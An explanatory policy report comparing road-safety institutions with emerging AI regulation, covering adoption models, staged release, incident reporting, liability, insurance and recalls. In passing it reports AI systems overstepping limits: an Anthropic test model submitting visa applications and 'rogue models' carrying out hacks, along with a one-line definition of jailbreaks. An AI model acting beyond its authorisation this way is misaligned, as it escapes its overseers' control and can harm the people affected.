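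The aviation model depends on trained and licensed operators, a small number of manufacturers, and accidents conspicuous enough for investigators to examine every one. Investigators must also be able to trace the cause and have it corrected in every aircraft of the same type. Driverless taxis meet these conditions fairly well, and diagnostic software in hospitals might too. Consumer chatbots don't, because their users need no licence, most of their failures never reach an investigator, and nobody can trace a bad reply to a broken component.

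Nuclear regulation is designed for a limited number of known sites, scarce physical materials, and accidents too severe to learn from by trial and error. These conditions resemble frontier risk more than aggregate harm. Even for frontier AI, Hatz lists large differences: software is intangible and hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, it changes very fast, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger. Some researchers would therefore control advanced chips, which are physical objects. Chip controls would do little about a mid-capability model that runs on a phone.

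Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where it fails. For example, understanding why an inspection agency for nuclear material would struggle with software can help governments decide what to build instead. The comparison with cars can be useful in the same way. Cars are also a better guide to mass use than aviation or nuclear power, because the public doesn't operate airliners or reactors, but hundreds of millions of amateurs drive unsupervised, as they now use chatbots.

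## Is it safer to spread AI slowly or to learn from using it?

A government worried about hundreds of millions of people using chatbots unsupervised can slow the spread of AI until it knows more about the harm, or let AI spread and correct whatever goes wrong. Economists have modelled both policies and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out about harm.

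### The argument for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, such as schools and banks, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The old technology's quality, $Q_O$, grows at rate $g_O$, and the new technology's quality, $Q_N$, grows at a faster rate, $g_N$. A sector that switches produces $\alpha Q_N$ a year instead of $Q_O$.

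People assign a probability $\mu$ to the new technology being dangerous. If it is, the danger emerges at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, an event the two economists call a disaster. From then on, a sector that uses the technology suffers damage of $\delta Q_N$ a year, where $\delta$ varies by sector, so a more capable technology does more damage. Each sector would then be better off switching back, but with probability $\eta$ it can't. For instance, a school system might discover that chatbots harm pupils' learning but be unable to get rid of them.

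Every year without a disaster is mildly good news, and Bayes' rule gives the speed at which people become more confident:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

This speed doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so people learn just as much by waiting. Before any disaster, a sector should switch only if

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right],$$

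where $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, $\mu\lambda\eta$ is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back, and the bracket is the total loss if that happens. Sectors with little to lose adopt first. The others follow as $\mu$ falls and the technology improves, usually at an accelerating pace.

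In one numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the danger takes 20 years on average to emerge. Yearly damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half of the adopters can't switch back to the old technology. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

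A better technology should spread more slowly when its benefits grow faster. A yearly amount growing at $g_N$ has a total value today of $1/(\rho-g_N)$ times its current size, which is 71 times at 2.6 percent growth and 500 times at 3.8 percent. Irreversible damage therefore destroys far more value when growth is faster, while a year's delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit, about a 500th instead of a 71st. Faster growth does bring the first adopters forward, from about year 18 to year 9 by the paper's formula, but from about year 22 the faster-growing technology should be the less widely used of the two.

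This result holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed the value of what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption, though gradual adoption is still best. False citations almost certainly fall into this second case, while a lasting loss of skill among schoolchildren might not. The 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 20 percent, for example, is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

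Firms left to themselves adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. If $\gamma$ is the part they bear, the tax that corrects this is

$$\tau = \mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{\delta-\gamma}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N.$$

In the slower-growing example, a sector whose potential damage to other people equals its own output would initially pay about 36 percent of that output in tax. Setting such a tax for every sector requires very detailed knowledge. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first, and firms may be most eager to adopt the technology where it could harm the public most. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy. They also consider banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe, while allowing it in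 others. In their model, some ban of this kind is always better than no regulation, and combining it with a tax is better still.

### The argument for learning from use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, starts from a different assumption about learning. His model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) has two periods, and in each a government chooses a level of AI use from 0 (none) to 1 (full use). Full use brings a benefit $b$ per period. With probability $\mu$, AI is harmful, and full use then also does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$.

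Regulators learn about the harm only from use. If AI is harmful and its use in the first period is $x_1$, they notice with probability $x_1$. If they notice nothing, they lower their estimate of the danger to

$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{\mu(1-x_1)}{\mu(1-x_1) + (1-\mu)}.$$

With no use, $x_1$ is zero and the estimate stays at $\mu$, however long they wait.

Suppose the government can withdraw AI after the first period. Full use from the start then has an expected value of

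$$b - \mu d + \beta(1-\mu)b,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the second period. The last term is what reverses the usual advice. It contains no damage, because a government that has seen the harm will have withdrawn AI. Without learning, the government should allow AI only if $\mu$ is below $b/d$. With learning, it should do so whenever

$$\mu < \frac{(1+\beta)b}{d+\beta b}.$$

(The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its algebra gives a plus.) If the damage is four times the benefit and both periods count equally, the limit rises from 25 to 40 percent. Between those limits, the government should expect AI to do more harm than good at first, but allow it anyway in order to learn from its use.

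When adoption is irreversible, information is worth less because the government can't fully act on it. An optimistic government should then hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic one may still want to allow a little use to learn from it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the argument, concludes that a pause is useful only if people learn something during it.

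Gans doubts that laboratory tests can reveal harms such as misinformation or disruption to education, because these depend on how people respond to AI. The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues partly supports him, since chatbots that did well when tested alone did badly when real users consulted them. But the researchers learned this from 1,298 volunteers, without waiting for millions of patients to use the chatbots.

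### An example with two periods

The disagreement comes down to whether information arrives without use and whether a government can undo adoption. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 30 percent chance of doing damage of 4 per period. A harmful AI then costs 3 on balance, and the expected result of one period's use is

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2.$$

In a simplified example, a government can allow full use of AI now or wait one period. A full period of use reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. If information arrives without use, a period of waiting also reveals this.

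| | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| **Information comes only from use** | Use now: 0.5; wait: 0 | Use now: −0.4; wait: 0 |
| **Information arrives anyway** | Use now: 0.5; wait: 0.7 | Use now: −0.4; wait: 0.7 |

In the top left cell, using AI now loses 0.2 in the first period, but in the second the government keeps AI only if it is safe, which adds $0.7 \times 1$. If the government waits, it learns nothing, faces the same odds a period later and still declines to use AI, so using AI now is better. If the government would learn whether AI is safe without using it, it should wait, because it can get the 0.7 without losing the 0.2. If it can't withdraw AI, it should also wait, because using AI now risks another loss of 0.2 in the second period.

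These answers matter most when the expected benefit and harm are close. If the chance of harm were 10 percent instead of 30, using AI now would be best in all four cases, and if it were 50 percent, using AI now would be best in none of them.

### Which assumptions fit cars?

Engineers learned much of what they know about fatal crashes from real ones, as Gans's model would suggest. But they learned little from use alone. Nearly 38,000 Americans died on the roads in 1937, yet DeHaven's group did not start collecting crash reports until the 1950s, and the national census of fatal crashes began only in 1975. For decades hardly anyone was looking for patterns in crashes, so the chance of noticing one didn't rise in proportion to the amount of driving.

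Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that knowledge comes with time fits the history of road deaths no better. Engineers could have crashed cars with dummies inside in the 1920s and seen what a rigid steering column does to a driver's chest. They didn't need millions of motorists for that, but somebody had to decide to run the tests.

The example can include this effort. Suppose that information comes only from use and the government can withdraw AI, but regulators notice a real harm only with probability $s$. An unnoticed harm continues into the second period, so using AI now and keeping it unless they notice harm is worth

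$$-0.2 + 0.7 - 0.3(1-s)\times 3 = 0.9s - 0.4.$$

This is positive only if $s$ is above about 44 percent. Below that, waiting is better even under Gans's assumptions, so the case for learning from use depends on people collecting and studying the evidence.

In principle, Americans could have reversed the adoption of cars, and they did drive much less under wartime restrictions. But after the war they drove more than ever, and more and more homes and shops were in places hard to reach without a car. Motorists objected even to the ignition interlock, and Congress banned it.

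Governments reduced road deaths by making driving safer rather than abolishing it. Neither basic model includes this response, since the only remedy in both is to stop using the technology. Reducing a technology's harm can be as valuable as being able to withdraw it. If regulators in the example couldn't withdraw AI but could reduce its damage from 4 to 1 once they had noticed it, a harmful AI would have no net effect in the second period, and using it now would again be worth 0.5.

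The better policy therefore depends on how easily the harm can be undone. A company can fix a hosted chatbot's wrong answers within days, which favours learning from use as long as someone checks the answers. Deepfake software that thousands of people have copied is much closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's irreversible case, as are skills that a generation of pupils never learned.

### China's record in aviation and nuclear power

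Fast expansion does not always bring a long period of deaths. Jeffrey Ding, whose theory of national power favours diffusion, is studying why China has a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. In an interview with AI2050, the fellowship programme behind the project, he says China often leads the world on safety measures in these fields. When American aviation officials helped India improve its safety system, they pointed to China as a model.

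Many experts would have expected the opposite. They associate safety in dangerous industries with a free press and democratic institutions, and remember Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India. Ding's tentative explanation is that one airline's crash damages the reputation of every airline, so international industry associations have a strong reason to help their weakest members. Companies share safety data with one another in confidence and press poor performers to improve. The nuclear industry formed such an association after Chernobyl.

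China also had to persuade people to report mistakes. American aviation protects staff who do so, but Chinese staff were afraid of punishment. According to Ding's early interviews, the authorities solved this by punishing failure to report more severely. The associations disclose little, so other researchers will find it hard to check how much these practices contributed.

China's safety record in other industries is less impressive. In July 2011, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people, after the network had expanded very rapidly. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2011) blamed the crash on impatience for results and warned that China was building nuclear plants the same way. In response to the crash, the government lowered train speeds and suspended approval of new lines, so it too slowed down to learn.

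Road traffic is a closer parallel to consumer AI, and China did much worse there. The World Health Organization estimated that about 256,000 people died on Chinese roads in 2016, more than four times the official count of about 58,000. The state obtained careful reports from airlines but apparently missed most road deaths. Airlines employ trained people whom a regulator can identify and punish for not reporting problems. If a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose for a child's medicine, the parent has no duty to report the error and may never connect it with the child's illness.

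Ding's findings might apply better to the companies that make the models. There are few leading developers, and they could share incident reports in confidence, as airlines do. They would have less reason to do so than airlines, though, unless customers who heard about one chatbot's failure also abandoned its competitors. Ding adds that there is no concrete picture yet of what an AI accident looks like, and that in other industries it usually took a severe loss of life to prompt new safety arrangements.

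### Starting with a small group

A government or company can also release AI to a few people, study the results and then decide whether to expand. Suppose that 5 percent of people use the AI in the first period of the example, and that regulators study them closely enough to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a real harm. If they can't withdraw AI from those users, the trial is worth

$$0.05 \times (-0.2) + 0.7 - 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 3 \approx 0.47.$$

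Full use now would be worth −0.4, and waiting without information would be worth 0. If withdrawal is possible, the trial is worth 0.51, slightly more than full use in that case. Waiting is still best if information arrives without any use.

The 80 percent is an assumption, but even a small share of a very large public can supply plenty of evidence. If the hypothetical assistant has a billion uses a day, 5 percent of them is 50 million conversations, and its one-in-a-million fault would appear about 50 times a day. Regulators are more likely to run short of people to follow up the cases than to run short of cases. Slow harms are harder to detect, because a loss of skill may take years to show, however many people join the trial.

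In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend a policy of this kind. The regulator either permits general release or requires a test on a limited group, then uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the product. They think unregulated developers would release too widely, because developers bear little of the harm to others and tend to be optimistic about it. Making developers pay for the damage would not fully solve this, since optimistic developers would expect to pay little. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the only way to address the risks is to "ship product and learn". A staged release also lets the company learn from use, but exposes far fewer people while it does so.

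Guerreiro and colleagues give Project Glasswing as a real example. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model a restricted release to learn about the risks before deploying it more widely. They remark that when they first presented their own model, many people thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product for this reason. Glasswing shows that a developer will sometimes do so voluntarily. We can learn less from it about aggregate harm, because selected early users are unlikely to behave like the general public.

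Waymo's city-by-city expansion is a better example for everyday harm. Its early passengers were members of the public, and the company counted miles and crashes. By the time it reached new cities, it could compare its injury rate with that of human drivers.

A firm has its own reasons to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) treats a pilot as a choice between waiting and full deployment, in which the firm spends a limited sum to learn how AI works in its own organisation and can still abandon the technology. But the firm may learn only whether AI is profitable, not whether it harms people outside the firm.

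In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) extend the idea to more than two stages. In their model, people learn both from use and from the passage of time, and adoption is irreversible. The regulator limits how far use may grow in each period and revises the limit as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much it stands to gain. A company with private reasons for caution can go more slowly than the limit, which also protects the public.

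The original disagreement is narrower than the two models suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman call experiments in a few sectors an important subject for future work, and *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) calls for small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Neither approach works well for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after publication, so any testing has to come before it.

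## Which of these safety institutions exist for AI?

Most of the institutions that made driving safer have some counterpart for AI in December 2026, but the binding ones cover two fairly narrow groups. European laws and American state laws require the biggest developers to prepare for catastrophes, and older regulators oversee single-purpose products, such as robotaxis and diagnostic software. A general chatbot that tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine falls largely outside both sets of rules. No American law clearly requires its developer to report the mistake, investigate it or withdraw the model.

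### Who has to report an incident?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The three laws follow one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They bind developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, describe the risks of each new frontier model, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. They have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois lawmakers also chose 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury may be imminent, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*.

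Few everyday harms would count as critical safety incidents, which include certain kinds of unauthorised access to a model's weights, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The hypothetical assistant that puts 365 people in hospital every year would not reach that threshold, because it harms them one at a time. Even 365 admissions in one afternoon might not count, because the definition concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models acting outside human control.

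The EU's AI Act imposes a wider duty. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code that spells out the duty gives developers 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health. The poisoning of one child could therefore be reportable in Europe if the developer learned of it, which it usually wouldn't.

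The AI Office gained its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, a date EU lawmakers kept when they postponed other parts of the Act, according to ComplexDiscovery. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Illinois covers only companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2 percent of revenue.

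The US government asks for reports, but no federal statute requires them from AI developers in general. In October 2026 a White House task force told companies to immediately report and fix any rogue behaviour by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force acted because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. A defence undersecretary is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

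Companies have had to report incidents involving some ordinary products for years. Operators of driverless cars report crashes to NHTSA, and makers of medical devices report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, recommended similar reporting for AI after release, because even well-designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. It noted that a legal threshold can be based on the number of users instead of computing power. A user threshold would cover a popular mid-capability chatbot that the state frontier laws leave out.

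From July 2027, California will collect one official statistic on chatbots each year. Its law on companion chatbots (SB 243) requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. The statistic counts referrals rather than injuries, and a company that detects more distress will look worse than one that detects less. But companies must report their figures even when they are unflattering.

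### Who investigates?

In the United States, the independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes without deciding who should pay or go to prison. It investigated the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. It found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk and kept reclassifying her. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and the inattentive safety driver. The board can only make recommendations, but other companies could read what had gone wrong.

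Nobody investigates individual deaths this way for chatbots. When a user dies, detailed evidence usually emerges only if the family sues, and a settlement may end the case before the public learns much. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, but that inquiry covered the companies' general practices, not particular deaths.

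From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted report, as Greenberg Traurig explains. The auditor must judge whether the company substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The audit is more like a factory inspection of procedures than a crash investigation, and it applies only to frontier developers.

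### Standards and tests before release

The EU has the most ambitious product standards for AI, but most of them do not apply yet. The AI Act allows high-risk uses if the provider manages risks, keeps records, allows human oversight and meets standards of accuracy. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them by adopting an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to those built into products such as lifts or medical devices from 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone systems.

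One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies had not finished the detailed technical standards companies need to know what the law's general wording requires, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. American carmakers faced roughly the opposite problem, because an agency was writing rules for technology that hardly anyone had tried. But the postponement adds 16 months for the stand-alone group. If the use of these systems grew as fast as the number of people using Chinese AI apps did, it would more than double in that time.

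The amendment also tightened the law in one respect by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It directly addresses the Grok episode and covers both cheap image apps and frontier models. Regulators can enforce it against companies, but hardly against free programs already in circulation. The duty on providers to make AI-generated content detectable was postponed to the same date, according to the law firm VdA.

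China comes closest to approving ordinary chatbots before their release. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if their service could influence public opinion. Under the technical standard for the assessment, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones.

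Much of this test is about political content. It covers accuracy mainly for specialised services such as medicine, and a 90 percent pass rate would be useless for finding a fault that occurs once in a million uses. Still, the system shows that a state can require every large consumer chatbot to take a common test before release, and hundreds of services have passed it. China's rules also require providers to label AI-generated content.

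In the United States, testing AI models before release is mostly voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of advanced models, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that officials get early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks but have no authority to approve or block a launch.

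On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord at the White House promising internal controls, internal and outside audits, and board supervision. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord had no dates until December. The companies have now agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then.

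The companies can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Even a binding version would leave out most firms that build products on other companies' models.

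### Will the state laws survive?

Carmakers eventually had one national set of safety standards. AI companies want the same, and the Trump administration began pressing for it before there was a federal law to replace state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI rules. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs the courts or Congress to act.

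In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to a news report carried by ArcaMax, the draft would block frontier laws like California's but spare laws on the use or deployment of models. Under that wording, most state rules for companion chatbots would probably survive.

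In July, the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed committees by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

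### Can anyone order a recall?

NHTSA can order recalls of robotaxi fleets, and the FDA can order recalls of dangerous medical devices. In the EU, the AI Office can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model if it poses a catastrophic risk or otherwise breaches the AI Act. National authorities will have similar powers over high-risk systems.

Regulators have also acted against ordinary AI products without an AI law, but they had to fit the harm into laws about privacy or unfair business practices. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks while it made changes. In December 2023 the FTC banned the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, because its system had wrongly flagged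 customers as likely shoplifters, and ordered it to delete the models it had built from their pictures.

No American agency has a general power to recall an AI model. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed hacks by rogue models. Neither proposal is aimed at models that make many small mistakes every day.

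A formal recall power may matter less for hosted chatbots than it did for cars, since a company can withdraw a bad update without an order. It would matter if the company disagreed that there was a fault, or profited from it.

### Liability

Liability is the only institution on the list that covers both frontier models and ordinary products, because courts in every country can hear cases involving AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

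Cases against the makers of general models are harder because judges first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, like a car, or speech, like a magazine article. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling that other families could rely on.

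Voluntary standards may have more legal force than they appear to. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which the court held that it was negligent to operate a tugboat without a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly had none. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. On this reasoning, a court could treat the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk as evidence of what a careful developer does. Plaintiffs might also cite the control standards that the six companies have promised for January. But Mashaw and Harfst found that courts usually measured car designs against industry practice, and one tugboat case is weak evidence that judges will hold AI developers to a higher standard than their industry's own.

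The European Union has gone further by rewriting its law on defective products. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, and the company must then disprove it. Companies also remain responsible for faults caused by later updates or by a failure to supply security updates.

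The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so someone unfairly refused credit or given a debt like those in Robodebt would have to rely on another law. A separate proposal on AI liability might have covered some of these cases, but the Commission abandoned it in early 2025.

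Even a claim over physical injury could fail. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the information, not the physical paper. The new directive still excludes information as such. If a chatbot tells someone to take a medicine for five days instead of two, a court will have to decide whether this is a software defect or only bad advice, and companies will surely argue that it is bad advice.

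### Why are insurers nervous?

Most drivers must carry liability insurance, but no such general duty exists for AI. Some specific uses do have one. In California, for example, a company must show that it can pay up to $5 million in damages before it tests driverless cars on public roads.

Many businesses assume that their ordinary liability policy would cover a chatbot's mistakes, and policies that never mention AI may well cover them. But insurers have started to add explicit exclusions. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies. Berkley's exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans yet to use its own. Since January 2026 American insurers have also been able to adopt standard exclusions for generative AI from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the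 industry.

Insurers can cope with a large loss to one customer. They worry more about a fault in a single model that hits thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss from AI. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a fund of $20 million is enough in all but about one year in 600. If every firm uses the same model and they all have the loss in the same year, then one year in a hundred the insurer owes $1 billion, 50 times the fund. Signing up more customers who use the same model does not reduce this risk.

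Other insurers are willing to cover AI. Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests a model first, and the policy pays if performance later drops, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own standard before arranging cover.

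These policies could do for AI what crash ratings and premiums did for cars, because a firm that uses a poorly tested model would pay more. But they mostly protect the business that buys them, and buying is optional. A policy that pays only when accuracy falls below its starting level also doesn't cover the 5 percent of answers that the model has gotten wrong all along.

### Rules for the people who use it

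Using a chatbot requires no licence, and such a licence is hard to imagine. Governments regulate particular uses. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Judges fine lawyers who cite invented cases. Like drink-driving laws, the criminal ban and the fines apply to the person who misuses the tool, whichever model that person chose.

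Organisations that deploy AI have a few duties of their own. Federal agencies in the United States had until April 2026 to test their high-impact AI systems, assess the effects and arrange human oversight. Agencies that didn't do this had to stop using the systems unless they obtained a waiver. In Europe, the corresponding duties for companies are part of the postponed high-risk rules. A bipartisan bill before Congress, the Doctors Not AI Act, would require human review when a health insurer refuses to pay.

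State laws on companion chatbots come closest to regulating everyday use. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users who show them to a crisis service, and remind people at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. California's SB 243 has similar rules, including break reminders for users the operator knows are minors. It lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

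These laws are binding and cover ordinary products regardless of how much computing power was used to train them, but they address only one type of harm. A chatbot could obey every rule in both states and still give dangerous advice about epilepsy medicine. China's internet regulator published similar draft rules in December 2025. They would require providers of human-like chatbots to remind users to pause after two hours and to have a person take over when a user talks about suicide.

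### Who publishes ratings?

No government gives AI products safety stars, but some private groups publish similar ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned mainly with catastrophic risk, grades leading developers, and no company got more than a C+ in 2025. Common Sense Media, an American charity, rates chatbots for families. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, tests how often chat models give unacceptable replies across 12 kinds of hazard and grades the results from poor to excellent.

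These ratings are not binding, and they measure different things. The institute grades companies' policies, which may not help a parent judge whether a chatbot's advice about fever medicine is reliable. The consortium tests replies to prepared prompts, so its results may not generalise to real use. Crash ratings changed cars because buyers could see them at the dealer and because every car was tested against the same barrier. A family choosing a free chatbot is unlikely to see any of the AI grades.

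### One regulator at work

The FDA has much more experience with AI than any frontier regulator. Its public list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and about three quarters of them help doctors read scans and other images. Makers brought nearly all of them to market by showing that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Once a device is in use, its maker must report a death or serious injury within 30 days of learning of it, and hospitals have reporting duties too.

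A 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum examined 950 of these devices. Sixty of them, about 6 percent, had been the subject of 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. So the approval process let through a fair number of faults that might have shown up in a trial with patients. But somebody noticed the faults, traced them to a named product and corrected them, and we can't say the same of wrong answers from chatbots.

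The reporting is weaker. Boris Babic and colleagues, in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, found 943 reports of adverse events for 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and a handful of devices accounted for nearly all of them. The other devices probably have few reports because doctors seldom realise that software contributed to a missed tumour, and because the reporting form was designed for devices that break. It is possible, but less likely, that these devices hurt almost nobody.

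### The institutions compared

| Function | Road institution | AI counterpart in December 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | National census of fatal crashes | Binding for driverless cars, medical devices and frontier developers; widest in the EU | American reports on everyday chatbot injuries |
| Independent investigation | National Transportation Safety Board; university crash research | The same board for driverless cars; nothing for chatbots | A body that explains failures without deciding blame |
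| Standards and testing | Federal vehicle standards | Binding tests for chatbots in China; EU high-risk rules from December 2027; voluntary reviews of American frontier models | Tests of accuracy in ordinary use |
| Recall | NHTSA | EU AI Office for general models; NHTSA and FDA for their own products | A general American power; any way to recall open models |
| Liability | Courts, from *MacPherson* onwards | Courts everywhere; stricter EU product law for new products | Financial loss; bad advice that may count as information |
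| Insurance | Compulsory cover for drivers | Optional policies, with growing exclusions | Payment for injured third parties |
| Rules for users and deployers | Licences, traffic codes, drink-driving laws | Deepfake and companion chatbot laws; rules for US agencies | Most private uses of general chatbots |
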